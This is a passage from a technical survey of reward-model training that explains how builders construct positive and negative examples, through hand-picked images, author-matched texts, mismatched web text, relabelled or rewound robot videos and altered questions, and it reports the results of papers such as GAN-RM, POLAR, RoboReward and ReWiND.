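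Recognising which model wrote an answer is also easier than judging its quality. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* describes a classifier that uses eight properties of a response, including its helpfulness, harmlessness and length. It was trained with GPT-5.1 answers as positives and answers from a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, as negatives. Given one answer from each model, the classifier scored the GPT-5.1 answer higher 83% of the time when the intended reader was an adult and 91% when it was a child. When the classifier picked the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B answers to the same prompt, a judge model preferred the pick to a random alternative in only 58% of the comparisons that had a winner. The 16 answers were fairly similar, which probably explains part of the gap.

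Ordinary web text and captions can also be positives, on the assumption that what people published is better than the altered or misplaced text that a program supplies as negatives. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) applies this to image captions. The other two sources of positives are hand-picked finished outputs and answers from a model the builder trusts.

### Five hundred pictures as the standard

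To train their image reward model, GAN-RM, Liu and colleagues hand-picked 500 positives from JourneyDB, a large collection of pictures that people made with the commercial generator Midjourney. For the negatives, they gave randomly chosen JourneyDB prompts to the generator they wanted to improve and kept 500 of its images.

Each image goes through the vision encoder of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. A small network on top of the encoder converts its output into a probability that the image came from the chosen set. Training uses binary cross-entropy and updates only this small network. It still has about seven million weights, which is a lot for 1,000 images.

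To get more data, Liu and colleagues let the trained classifier label new images. The generator makes more pictures, and the classifier ranks them. The highest-scoring ones join the positives and an equal number of low-scoring ones join the negatives. Each new positive gets a label that falls with its rank $r$,

$$y = e^{-\alpha r},$$

so if $\alpha$ were 0.1, the tenth image would count as 0.37 of a positive. Retraining a classifier on its own opinions does little to correct its mistakes, and the gain was small. When the reward model picked the best image for each prompt, the picks averaged 0.071 on ImageReward with the extra data and 0.048 without it. Averaging several saved versions of the classifier gave 0.067.

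The generator then makes ten images for each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring images become a pair for direct preference optimisation. Liu and colleagues trained on 20,000 such pairs. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old open-source generator, the sampling took 24 hours and the training two hours on four graphics cards. The improved generator then produces new negatives, and the process repeats with the same 500 positives.

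The table compares the result after three rounds with Diffusion-DPO, which trains the generator directly on a million human preference labels. FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of target images, so lower is better. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. Higher is better on every measure except FID.

| Generator | Training | FID | ImageReward | PickScore | CLIPScore |
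|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 72.06 | −0.040 | 19.460 | 0.698 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 68.15 | 0.180 | 19.869 | 0.709 |
| | GAN-RM | 63.61 | 0.240 | 20.032 | 0.710 |
| SDXL | None | 62.83 | 0.790 | 21.235 | 0.744 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 63.24 | 1.033 | 21.628 | 0.765 |
| | GAN-RM | 61.95 | 0.893 | 21.305 | 0.753 |

FID favours GAN-RM because Liu and colleagues measured it against JourneyDB, the source of the positives. A lower FID therefore shows that the generator moved towards its target, but not necessarily that its pictures improved. PickScore should favour Diffusion-DPO, since both were trained on the same human labels, yet GAN-RM scores higher on it with Stable Diffusion 1.5. GAN-RM needed more than one round to get ahead. Its ImageReward score was 0.099 after the first round, well below Diffusion-DPO's 0.180, and 0.223 after the second.

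On SDXL, a newer generator trained on about ten times as much data, GAN-RM trails Diffusion-DPO on every metric except FID. SDXL's ordinary images were already closer to JourneyDB, so training with the classifier probably improved them less.

In a user study by Liu and colleagues, 14 volunteers from outside the research each saw 50 pairs of images, one from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and one from the trained version. They preferred the trained version 74.4% of the time, which is good evidence that the 500 positives had qualities people like. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a weak baseline, and the study included no images from Diffusion-DPO.

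The number of positives hardly affected FID, which was 66.98 with 50 positives and 66.13 with 500. Fifty pictures contain little information about how to draw any particular thing, so I suspect the classifier mostly learns the general look of the collection.

### A score that ignores the prompt

GAN-RM computes its score from the image alone. If the prompt asks for a dog on a beach and the generator produces a good image of a castle, the image gets the same score as if the prompt had asked for a castle. This caused no visible harm in the quality experiment, where CLIPScore rose slightly. The positives and negatives in that experiment came from the same collection of subjects, and both images in each training pair were for the same prompt.

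In the safety experiment, Liu and colleagues used 15,690 safe images as positives, over thirty times as many as in the quality experiment, and the negatives came from 15,690 unsafe prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the measure of inappropriate content fell from 42 to 18, but CLIPScore also fell, from 0.698 to 0.591. On SDXL, inappropriate content fell from 51 to 17 and CLIPScore from 0.673 to 0.613.

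Safety training should lower CLIPScore somewhat, because a harmless picture is a bad match for a harmful prompt. However, the score doesn't favor a harmless picture that keeps the rest of the requested scene over a harmless picture of something else. Using the reward model only to choose among ten images reduced inappropriate content and CLIPScore less than training did, to 34 and 0.659. A reward model that also receives the prompt could learn to check whether the image fits it, but only if some of the negatives are good images that don't fit their prompts.

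### Separating the wanted quality from its company

The images chosen as good examples can also differ from the others in irrelevant ways that a classifier learns to reward. Real oil paintings show more ships and fruit bowls than web photographs do, so a classifier meant to reward convincing oil painting could learn to reward those subjects instead.

Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, try to remove such differences for one attribute at a time. They use about 60,000 captioned images with tags for subject, scene, style and so on. For each positive, a program looks for negatives that match it in overall appearance and on the tags outside the group that contains the attribute.

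They also address the gap between real images and what the generator can make. The generator draws each picture twice from the same random starting point, using prompts that differ only in whether they include the attribute. These drawings show which real images are close to what the generator can make, and the reward model trains on those images as a separate group. The program discards any real image labeled as lacking the attribute if it resembles the drawings with the attribute but not those without it, because its label is doubtful.

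To test this, Weng and colleagues kept the generator, the training method and the number of steps fixed and changed only the reward model's data. They scored each result as a percentile among the untrained generator's attempts at the attribute, so the starting point is about 50. The average rose from 57.3 with the plain real data to 62.9 with the full sorting procedure for muscular figures, and from 74.5 to 76.1 for oil painting. Sorting helped most with muscular figures, where the attribute is a local detail and there is more irrelevant content to confuse the classifier.

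They also tried training on the generator's own drawings, using those with the attribute as positives and those without it as negatives. The content of each pair matches almost perfectly, but the averages were 55.0 for muscular figures and 67.1 for oil painting, both lower than with the plain real data. This is probably because the generator's attempts at an oil painting are weak, and a reward model trained on weak positives doesn't learn to prefer stronger ones.

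### Positives that need not be good

Dou and colleagues take a more radical approach with a method called POLAR. In its first stage a positive is simply a text by the same author as another text, whether or not either is any good. A program picks two language models at random from a large pool and gives both the same opening passage. One model writes two continuations, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and the other writes one, $B_1$. The reward model reads the passage $p$, a reference text and a candidate text, and it learns to give $A_2$ a higher score than $B_1$ when $A_1$ is the reference:

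$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(r(p, A_1, A_2) - r(p, A_1, B_1)\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the output by the reference's author treated as the winner. Even a clumsy continuation by a weak model is a positive whenever the reference is another continuation by the same model. The rationale is that if a reward model can measure how much one author's writing differs from another's, the builder can decide later which author to use as the target.

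The pool had 184 models, 78 of which were snapshots of a single model at different points in its training. Together they produced 3.6 trillion tokens of text. Some models got stuck repeating themselves, and the team shortened the repetition but left some of it in, since it is part of how those models write. Training the larger reward model, which has 7 billion parameters, took 175 hours on 912 high-end graphics processors.

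The second stage brings in people. Staff ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best answer $A$ becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best, $B$, above the worst, $C$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(r(p, A, B) - r(p, A, C)\right).$$

POLAR still uses human labels, but not many. WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model that Dou and colleagues used for comparison, learned from about 15 million preference examples.

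In reinforcement learning, POLAR scores the policy's answer by comparing it with a reference answer to the same prompt. Dou and colleagues prepared 1.25 million prompts, each with a reference answer from GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3, so at this stage a trusted model's answer is the standard for good work. Llama-3.1-8B's average score over 20 benchmarks rose from 47.36 to 56.33 with POLAR and to 49.64 with WorldPM. The average for a larger policy, Qwen2.5-32B, rose from 64.49 to 70.47 with POLAR and to 67.15 with WorldPM.

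The pre-training also improves steadily with size. Across five models with between 50 million and one billion parameters, the validation loss followed

$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large therefore has a loss about 9% lower. This loss measures how well the model recognises authors, which isn't the same as being useful in training. But size did seem to help there too, since the 7-billion-parameter version took Llama to 56.33 and the 1.8-billion-parameter version took it to 52.71.

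### Which part of POLAR does the work

Unlike an ordinary reward model, POLAR uses a reference answer and pre-training. Dou and colleagues removed these one at a time. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter reward model. The policy was InternLM3-8B, which averaged 56.49 before training.

| Reward model | Agreement with human preferences | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|
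| Human rankings only | 70.8% | 59.73 |
| Human rankings and a reference answer | 76.5% | 60.76 |
| The same, after pre-training | 76.3% | 63.18 |

Pre-training does little or nothing to improve the reward model's agreement with people, but it adds 2.4 points to the score of a policy trained with that reward model. With the smaller reward model, it raised the policy's average from 59.45 to 62.60. A plausible reason is that a policy in training produces text unlike anything in the ranked data, and pre-training exposes the reward model to output from 184 models.

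Pre-training is not enough by itself, however. The smaller model agreed with people 74.0% of the time with the human rankings and 66.3% without them. Measuring the candidate's similarity to the reference with an off-the-shelf OpenAI text-embedding model gave 65.5%, so knowing who wrote a text is apparently not much more informative than knowing whether it resembles a good one.

Good answers can also be used without a reward model, by training the policy to copy them, and Dou and colleagues tried this with the same 1.25 million good answers. Copying left InternLM3-8B at 56.44, no better than where it started, and took Qwen2.5-32B only to 65.82. Results were more mixed with the demonstrations from GPT-5.1. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* reports that copying 4,000 of them beat training on the learned reward alone, and that doing both in turn worked best. The trained model's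 answers beat the original model's 79.0% of the time after copying, 72.1% after reward training and 85.8% after both.

### What comes in with the source

The drawback of letting a source define "good" is that its other habits also become part of the standard. In one of POLAR's examples, the prompt asks how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference answer is a short sentence giving the correct number, 3. A word-for-word copy of the reference scores 0.69. An answer that counts through the letters and also arrives at 3 scores −6.48, while a wrong answer in the reference's wording scores −9.52. Both correct answers rank above the wrong one, but the gap between them, which comes from wording, is more than twice the gap between the lower-scoring correct answer and the wrong one. Training a policy on these scores therefore strongly rewards it for writing like the reference.

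The second example is a request for a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*. A good summary that takes a different approach from the reference scores −6.92. A near-copy of the reference with the plot details wrong, including dark wizards that aren't in the book, scores −7.71, so its similar wording almost makes up for the errors.

Length affects scores in the same way. The classifier with GPT-5.1's answers as positives scored longer answers higher because length was one of the things that distinguished GPT-5.1's answers from the policy's, not because anyone had decided that longer answers were better.

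A model trained this way may also fail to acquire its source's strengths. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* used GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts as positives. GPT-4o, as judge, gave the resulting 14-billion-parameter model 52.1 on general chat, slightly above GPT-5-Chat's 51.7. The small model is very unlikely to be better than its teacher, so part of its score probably reflects the style of its answers.

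Maths is a harder test of substance. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same method with GPT-5.2 as the source and a 4-billion-parameter policy. The policy's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose only from 24.17% to 27.52%. It reached 65.02% when the rewards came instead from written criteria, which a model drew up by comparing GPT-5.2's answers with the policy's. The gap is very large, though the comparison may be a little unfair to the older method, which got one pass through about 17,000 problems here and three passes through 200,000 prompts in the original work.

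Hong and colleagues also found that an answer's probability under a strong model can be a poor indicator of whether it is correct. They measured the probability of each answer in a fixed set of answers to the AIME problems under a larger, stronger model. A correct answer was more probable than an incorrect one only 35% of the time, which is below chance. They interpret this to mean that the stronger model's probabilities favour fluent, flawed reasoning over correct solutions in an unfamiliar style. A trained classifier would also take into account how common each answer is among the negatives, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a density ratio, but it is a reason to be cautious about the numerator.

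Using several good answers to each prompt can partly remedy this. Hong and colleagues drew their criteria from four answers by the stronger model, and this mattered more than any other design choice they tested. A feature that all four answers share is more likely to be necessary than one that appears in only one. Dou and colleagues also suggest using several references, particularly for open-ended tasks, though producing them costs more.

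## Making negatives by mismatching, relabelling and cutting short

The easiest way to make negatives is to pair good outputs with the wrong prompts. A builder with a thousand worked solutions can attach each one to a question it doesn't answer, which produces a thousand bad responses without any new writing. With robot recordings, a builder can also keep the video and change the instruction, or keep the instruction and cut the video off before the robot finishes.

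### Relevance without correctness

The log density ratio shows how much a reward model can learn from mismatched pairs. Let $p(o \mid x)$ be the probability of an output $o$ among the positives for the prompt $x$, and $p(o)$ its probability in the whole pool of positives, whatever prompt they came from. If the builder draws negatives at random from the pool, $p_-$ is simply $p(o)$, and the ideal score is

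$$s^*(x, o) = \log\frac{p(o \mid x)}{p(o)}.$$

An output scores high if it is much more likely after its prompt than after prompts in general. A stock phrase such as "I hope this helps" is about equally likely after any prompt, so it scores about zero.

Suppose the pool holds equal numbers of solutions to 1,000 questions, including the pencil question, and 5% of the solutions to each question contain a mistake. Correct solutions to the pencil question make up 95% of its positives and 0.095% of the pool. The ratio of these two shares is 1,000, so correct solutions score $\ln 1000$, or 6.91. Incorrect solutions to the pencil question make up 5% of its positives and 0.005% of the pool, so they have the same ratio and get the same score.

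Removing the faulty solutions from the pool doesn't solve the problem. With no faulty pencil solution in the data, the loss doesn't determine how to score one. A network that has learned to look for Maya and her pencils will probably score it high.

Mismatched pairs teach a reward model to judge whether an output fits its prompt, but they teach it very little about output quality. Learning to judge fit is still useful, because a reward model that ignores the prompt, as GAN-RM does, can't give a lower score to a good picture of the wrong thing.

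The model also learns more from mismatched solutions that closely resemble the right one. A solution about train timetables is an easy negative for the pencil question, because the model can reject it from the wording alone. A solution about someone who buys 9 packs of 12 pens is harder, because the model would have to read the numbers.

### Web pages as a supply of pairs

Mismatching needs only prompts and good responses, and a program can get both from any document by cutting it in two. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models this way on mathematical web pages, with no labels from people or judge models.

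They joined the pages into one stream of text and cut it into chunks of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each chunk became the prefix, which serves as the prompt, and the other 1,024 became the continuation. One page in their data asks for the height of a room with a floor of 24 by 48 feet and a diagonal of 56 feet, gives the answer, 16 feet, and then lists similar problems about boxes. Each prefix has its own continuation as the positive and the continuations of all the other chunks processed in the same training step as negatives, which is why researchers call them in-batch negatives.

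Let $s(p_i, r_j)$ be the score of continuation $r_j$ after prefix $p_i$. With $B$ chunks in a batch, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over every mismatch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j\neq i} -\log\sigma\big(s(p_i, r_i) - s(p_i, r_j)\big).$$

A batch of 32 chunks gives $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ combinations of prefix and continuation, of which 32 are real and 992 are mismatches. The loss compares each mismatch with the real continuation of the same prefix, so a batch of 32 gives 992 comparisons and a batch of 8 gives only 56. The training run used 11 million tokens, or about 7,200 chunks if the model saw each chunk once. That comes to roughly 220,000 comparisons with batches of 32 and 50,000 with batches of 8. The extra comparisons need no extra text, but they need more computation because the model has to read every prefix with every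 continuation.

Fan and colleagues added a second term, called score centring, which penalises large scores of either sign:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{centre}} = \mathbb{E}\left[s(p_i, r_i)^2 + \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(p_i, r_j)^2\right].$$

They multiplied this term by 0.01 and added it to the Bradley-Terry loss. The penalty stops the scores for a prompt from drifting up or down together, which the Bradley-Terry loss allows. It also limits the gap between scores. When the model can separate a pair perfectly, widening the gap always lowers the Bradley-Terry loss a little more. With the penalty, the total loss is lowest at a gap of about 3.4 points, with scores of about 1.7 and −1.7. In practice Fan and colleagues saw a gap of around 4. A strong reward model trained on curated preferences showed a similar gap on a sample of the same text.

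### Which choices mattered

The table shows how much a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, improved on RewardBench 2, in percentage points. Improvement is measured from the same model with a randomly initialised scoring layer. The default set-up uses batches of 32, web pages from FineMath, splits that can fall mid-sentence, and score centring. Every other row changes one of these.

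| Set-up | Maths | Safety | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |
| Batches of 16 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.7 | +6.7 |
| Batches of 8 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Splits only at sentence ends | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| A different web collection, InfiWebMath | +14.2 | +4.4 | +5.1 | +5.3 |
| No centring | +16.9 | +5.9 | +8.6 | +6.4 |

Each figure is the highest gain at any point in training, so figures in the same row can come from different points. This is how batches of 8 can gain 9.6 points on maths but only 1.0 overall. Outside maths, batches of 16 gave most of the benefit of larger batches, while maths kept improving up to 32.

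Where the program split the text mattered more than expected. Fan and colleagues attribute the weak result for splits at sentence ends to easier negatives. Their procedure for keeping sentences whole packs them into blocks and discards the blocks that don't fit, so each batch contains passages from unrelated pages. When a split can fall anywhere, neighbouring chunks of the same page often land in the same batch, and the model has to pick which of several passages on the same topic follows the prefix.

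This is plausible, but splitting mid-sentence also changes the task. The correct continuation has to complete an unfinished sentence, so the model can use grammar at the join as a clue. Some of the gain may come from learning to check the grammar, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The quality of the pages also matters. Earlier work had found FineMath better than InfiWebMath for teaching language models mathematics, and it was also better for training the reward models.

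Centring had little effect on the benchmark but a large effect on best-of-N. Fan and colleagues sampled answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, from an 8-billion-parameter model and used the reward model to pick among them. With centring, accuracy rose as N grew and then levelled off. Without centring, accuracy peaked at a small N and then fell until the reward model's picks were worse than random ones.

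Drifting scores can't explain this, because best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and a shift common to all of them doesn't change the winner. Fan and colleagues suspect that the uncentred model gives a few bad answers extremely high scores. A larger N makes it more likely that one of those answers is sampled and wins.

### How good the web-trained models are

The gains look large partly because the starting point is so low. Before training, five random initialisations of Llama-3.2-3B averaged about 26% on RewardBench 2, where guessing gets about 25% on most items. After training, the model scored 36.2%. The four reward models in the study ranged from 33.2% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama to 57.0% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that already followed instructions before this training. Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs,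 reaches 74.7% with the same 3-billion-parameter Llama base.

Fan and colleagues point out that their models rank in the top ten for their size, but the size groups are small, and the 1-billion-parameter model came third out of four.

They also used the 7-billion-parameter reward model to train policies with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and scores each one relative to the rest. A 3-billion-parameter policy improved from 26.8% to 42.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, close to the 43.9% it reached with the best Skywork model.

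However, as a control, Fan and colleagues trained the same policy with the reward model as it was before training on web text. Accuracy rose to 39.9%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on what the reward model learned from mismatched text. It may come from the policy's answers becoming less random, which matters because the test samples one answer per question, and from reporting the best of five passes through the data. The trained reward model did beat the untrained one in all four comparisons, but only by 0.7 to 2.1 points, about what one would expect from negatives that teach relevance.

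### One video, several instructions

Random mismatching would pair a video of a robot closing a drawer with an instruction about a mug. Lee and colleagues make the mismatch subtler by writing new instructions for each video, so that a successful recording becomes a near miss. In this counterfactual relabelling, the output stays fixed and the instruction changes until the output no longer satisfies it. It reverses hindsight experience replay, an older technique that turns a failed attempt into a success by relabelling it with something the robot did achieve.

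Their main source is Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Many of its datasets repeat one task in one scene, so they took at most 1,200 recordings from each. For every recording, GPT-5 mini receives one frame per second and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state. It then plans instructions that the video would satisfy to different degrees, and Qwen3, a small language model, writes them one at a time. If the video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove, "place pepper in the shelf" gets partial credit because the robot moved the pepper, while "clean the pot on the stove" gets none.

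Each example carries a score from 1 to 5 for the final state of the scene.

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the instruction has changed |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | Right place and intent, with one minor requirement missed |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

Lee and colleagues also clip the videos at an early, middle or late point and keep the original instruction, so the pepper might still be in the gripper when the video stops. GPT-5 mini then checks each relabelled or clipped example and rejects it if the instruction doesn't match the scene, for example by calling a piece of toy cheese a slice of sandwich, or if the score doesn't fit the rubric.

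Construction only partly determines these labels. The builder can be fairly sure that the pepper video doesn't satisfy an instruction about the shelf, but a judge model decides that it deserves a 3 and not a 2. The filter has the same weakness, because the model that planned the examples also decides which ones to keep.

Relabelling removes one large source of shortcuts. The same video appears with several scores, so the reward model cannot predict the label from the video alone and has to read the instruction. The remaining risk is that machine-written instructions sound different from the originals. Lee and colleagues tell the generator to match the style of the original, and they pass the original instructions through the same small Qwen3 model to correct spelling and grammar, which probably narrows the difference. Clipped videos introduce another shortcut because they are shorter than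 complete ones.

### Why grades and not pass or fail

Lee and colleagues chose five grades after an experiment in simulation. They trained a vision-language model to score complete recordings of three robot tasks in three ways: success or failure, progress on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and progress in five grades. They used each version as the reward for training a robot policy. The policy learned nearly as fast with either progress score as with the simulator's record of success, while the learned success-or-failure score did clearly worse.

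The comparison concerns learned rewards; the simulator's own pass-or-fail signal worked well. A learned scorer's mistakes may do less harm with the graded version because a mistake about success makes the whole reward wrong, while a mistake about progress usually shifts it by one step out of five. Lee and colleagues used five steps because people find them easier to label consistently than a continuous scale.

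In the same simulations, reward models with smaller errors on held-out recordings trained better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

### What the added negatives changed

The reward models, called RoboReward, are 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, trained on 45,072 scored examples. The training data also includes RoboArena, a set of good and bad real attempts by robot policies, with progress scores from people. A person checked each of the 2,831 examples in the test set.

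The table gives the average distance between the predicted and the true score for the smaller model, so lower is better.

| Training data | All test groups | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-VL as released) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Successful recordings and RoboArena | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, with relabelled instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, with relabelled instructions and clipped videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

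Without the constructed negatives, training made the model worse overall than it was before training. In that case, the training data included thousands of recordings from the Open X-Embodiment robots, all with a score of 5. On RoboArena, the constructed negatives barely changed the error, which was 0.797 without them and 0.806 with them.

Lee and colleagues attribute the difference between the columns to coverage. RoboArena's failures are real but all come from one type of robot, and a model trained on them doesn't learn to recognise failure elsewhere. The overall figure is an average over 23 groups of recordings, of which RoboArena is only one.

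RoboArena is the only group with natural failures. In the other 22, the failures in the test set come from the same relabelling and clipping as those in the training set. The improvement from 1.450 to 0.845 therefore shows that the model learned to recognise constructed failures, on new tasks and with labels that a person had confirmed. For RoboArena, every trained version had real examples to learn from. No version learned from constructed negatives alone, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would replace real failures.

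The way the examples were constructed may also have affected how other models ranked. GPT-5 mini had planned the instructions and filtered out the examples it disagreed with, which is a considerable advantage. It came second of the 22 models tested, with an error of 0.691, just behind the larger RoboReward model (0.665) and well ahead of the more powerful GPT-5 (0.811).

### Robots trained on the scores

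A stronger test is whether a real robot improves. Lee and colleagues started with a robot arm whose policy rarely succeeded at two unfamiliar tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a yellow towel and pulling out a drawer. They trained it for 6,000 steps on each task, with one reward at the end of every attempt. The table gives the success rate over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
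|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward did much better than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics. The Gemini model made basic errors. It gave 5 out of 5 when the gripper missed the drawer handle and the drawer stayed shut, but 2 out of 5 when the drawer opened. It also gave 5 out of 5 when the monkey was hanging above the towel. The comparison with human rewards is less certain, because the gap on the drawer task is only two attempts out of 20.

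### Playing the video backwards

Clipping shows the reward model an attempt that stops too soon, but not one that goes wrong after a good start, such as a robot picking up a cup and then dropping it. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) makes such examples from successful recordings by playing the video forward to some point, then backwards for a few frames. The reversed frames look much like a robot letting go of the cup.

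Their reward model gives a score after every frame. For a recording of $T$ frames with instruction $z$, the target after frame $t$ is $t/T$, so the score should climb steadily from near 0 to 1. For a recording of some other task, $o'$, the target is 0 throughout. The loss is the squared error,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R(o_{1:t}, z) - \frac{t}{T}\right)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(o'_{1:t}, z)^2,$$

where $o_{1:t}$ means the first $t$ frames.

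The second sum uses mismatching again, but without the cross-entropy. If frames like these go with this instruction a fraction $u$ of the time in the training data, the loss is smallest at $R = u \cdot t/T$. The score is therefore a classifier's probability of a match, multiplied by the progress so far. A half-finished recording with an 80% chance of matching its instruction should score 0.4.

For the rewound videos, the program picks a frame $i$, plays the recording up to it, and then plays $k$ frames in reverse. The targets fall at the same rate as they rose:

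$$\sum_{t=1}^{i}\left(R(o_{1:t}, z) - \frac{t}{T}\right)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{k}\left(R([o_{1:i}, o_{i-1:i-t}], z) - \frac{i-t}{T}\right)^2.$$

If a ten-frame video plays forward to frame 6 and then rewinds for three frames, the progress targets rise to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Some rewound videos are physically impossible, but Zhang and colleagues accept this because the reward model will never be given such videos in use. A more serious limitation is the assumption that progress is proportional to time, which fails whenever a robot pauses or takes a detour.

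To test the effect of rewinding, they trained a version without it and used it to rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at new simulated tasks. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.56, against 0.82 with rewinding. Both versions' scores correlated perfectly with time on successful recordings of the training tasks, so testing only on those would not have shown the difference.

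Marking every frame with its position in the video improved the scores on successful recordings of new tasks from 0.79 to 0.85, but lowered the correlation on mixed attempts from 0.82 to 0.71. The network probably learned to count frames as a shortcut, since later frames have higher targets in every successful video. Zhang and colleagues marked only the first frame.

On a real two-armed robot, an hour of reinforcement learning with ReWiND raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%. With a rival reward model, the same procedure raised it from 8% to 10%. In both cases a person watched the robot and gave a bonus for success, so the reward model didn't have to recognise the finished task by itself. In simulation, though, the bonus alone left the success rate close to zero, while adding ReWiND raised it to 79%. The reward model seems to be useful mainly for guiding the robot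 before it finishes the task.

### Choosing between two videos

Progress targets don't suit real failures. A robot might advance, drop the object and try again, and no simple formula gives the right score for each frame. It is much easier to say that the failed attempt is worse than a successful one. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) therefore trains a reward model on comparisons as well as progress, using over a million recordings from 21 embodiments (robots and humans).

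There are three kinds of pair. The first combines videos of two different tasks with the instruction for one of them. The video that matches the instruction is preferred, and the other gets a progress target of 0. In half of these pairs, both videos come from the same dataset, so that the model can't identify the matching video from the type of robot or the background. The second kind pairs a forward video with a rewound copy. The third pairs a better attempt at a task with a worse one, which may be a recorded failure.

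The model receives the instruction and both videos together and computes a single number $h$ for the pair, so it can compare the videos directly. The comparison loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with $h$ in place of the difference between two separate scores. When Liang and colleagues used the standard Bradley-Terry loss, with separate scores, Kendall's tau between the model's final scores and the true order of attempts fell from 0.64 to 0.33. Kendall's tau is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one.

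Two more loss terms train the model to produce the scores that a policy trains on. The model predicts progress after each frame of the first video as one of ten steps, with a cross-entropy loss. It also predicts whether the robot has finished, with a binary cross-entropy loss. The total loss is the unweighted sum of the three losses. Every video has eight frames, whatever its original length, so the model cannot use the number of frames to identify clipped videos.

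Liang and colleagues then left out one kind of pair at a time and tested on recordings from new scenes.

| Pairs used in training | Agreement with the true order | Gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 0.643 | 0.320 |
| No different-task pairs | 0.560 | 0.260 |
| No better and worse attempts | 0.585 | 0.235 |
| No rewound videos | 0.480 | 0.150 |

Rewinding contributed the most, although it uses only successful recordings and requires no further data collection. Different-task pairs did the least to separate successes from failures, which is unsurprising because they contain no information about how well a robot performed the right task.

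They also compared Robometer with the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model on a real robot that had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table among other objects. The reward model was used to detect when an attempt had succeeded. The success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. During training, 45 of RoboReward's 51 success detections were false, often because the robot had picked up the wrong object. All 18 of Robometer's detections were correct.

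Relabelled instructions were supposed to prevent this error. However, Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward to score an attempt once, after it finished. The test checked for success throughout each attempt, which gave RoboReward many more chances to make a mistake.

Robometer is still much better at recognising a wrong task than a poor attempt at the right one. On new recordings, it chose the video that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time when the two videos showed different tasks. When they showed better and worse attempts at the same task, it chose the better one 82.5% of the time.

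## Making negatives by writing or inserting errors

Mismatched solutions do little to teach a reward model to check arithmetic. That takes answers that address the pencil question but get it wrong, and language models can write thousands of them. A builder can ask for a bad answer outright or for a good answer to a slightly different question. The builder can also decide, before generating a second answer, whether it should be better or worse than the first, or insert an error into a finished answer.

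Writing a wrong answer or inserting an error into a correct one can leave features in the text that reveal how the negative was made. These features may be easier for a reward model to learn than the error.

### Answers to a slightly different question

A model that tries to write badly may do so in obvious ways. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) instead had the model write a good answer to a different question. The paper used 20,582 instructions that people had typed to a chatbot, all of which needed some reasoning. The language model Mixtral answered each one normally, and that answer became the positive. Mixtral then altered the instruction so that it stayed closely related but meant something different, and wrote a high-quality answer to the altered version, which became the negative for the original instruction.

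In the pencil question, the altered version might have Maya receive 15 pencils instead of giving them away. A careful solution to that version ends in 99. Its reasoning is sound and it is as well written as the positive, so the reward model can reject it only by checking it against the original question. If the altered question is too close to the original, the same answer may be correct for both, and the solution becomes a mislabelled negative.

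Wang and colleagues also tried asking directly for bad answers to the same instructions. Their judge model scored 80.7% on RewardBench when trained with these as negatives and 83.8% when the negatives were answers to altered questions. The untrained model scored 75.4%, so even the cruder negatives improved its score.

### Training a judge on verdicts with a known answer

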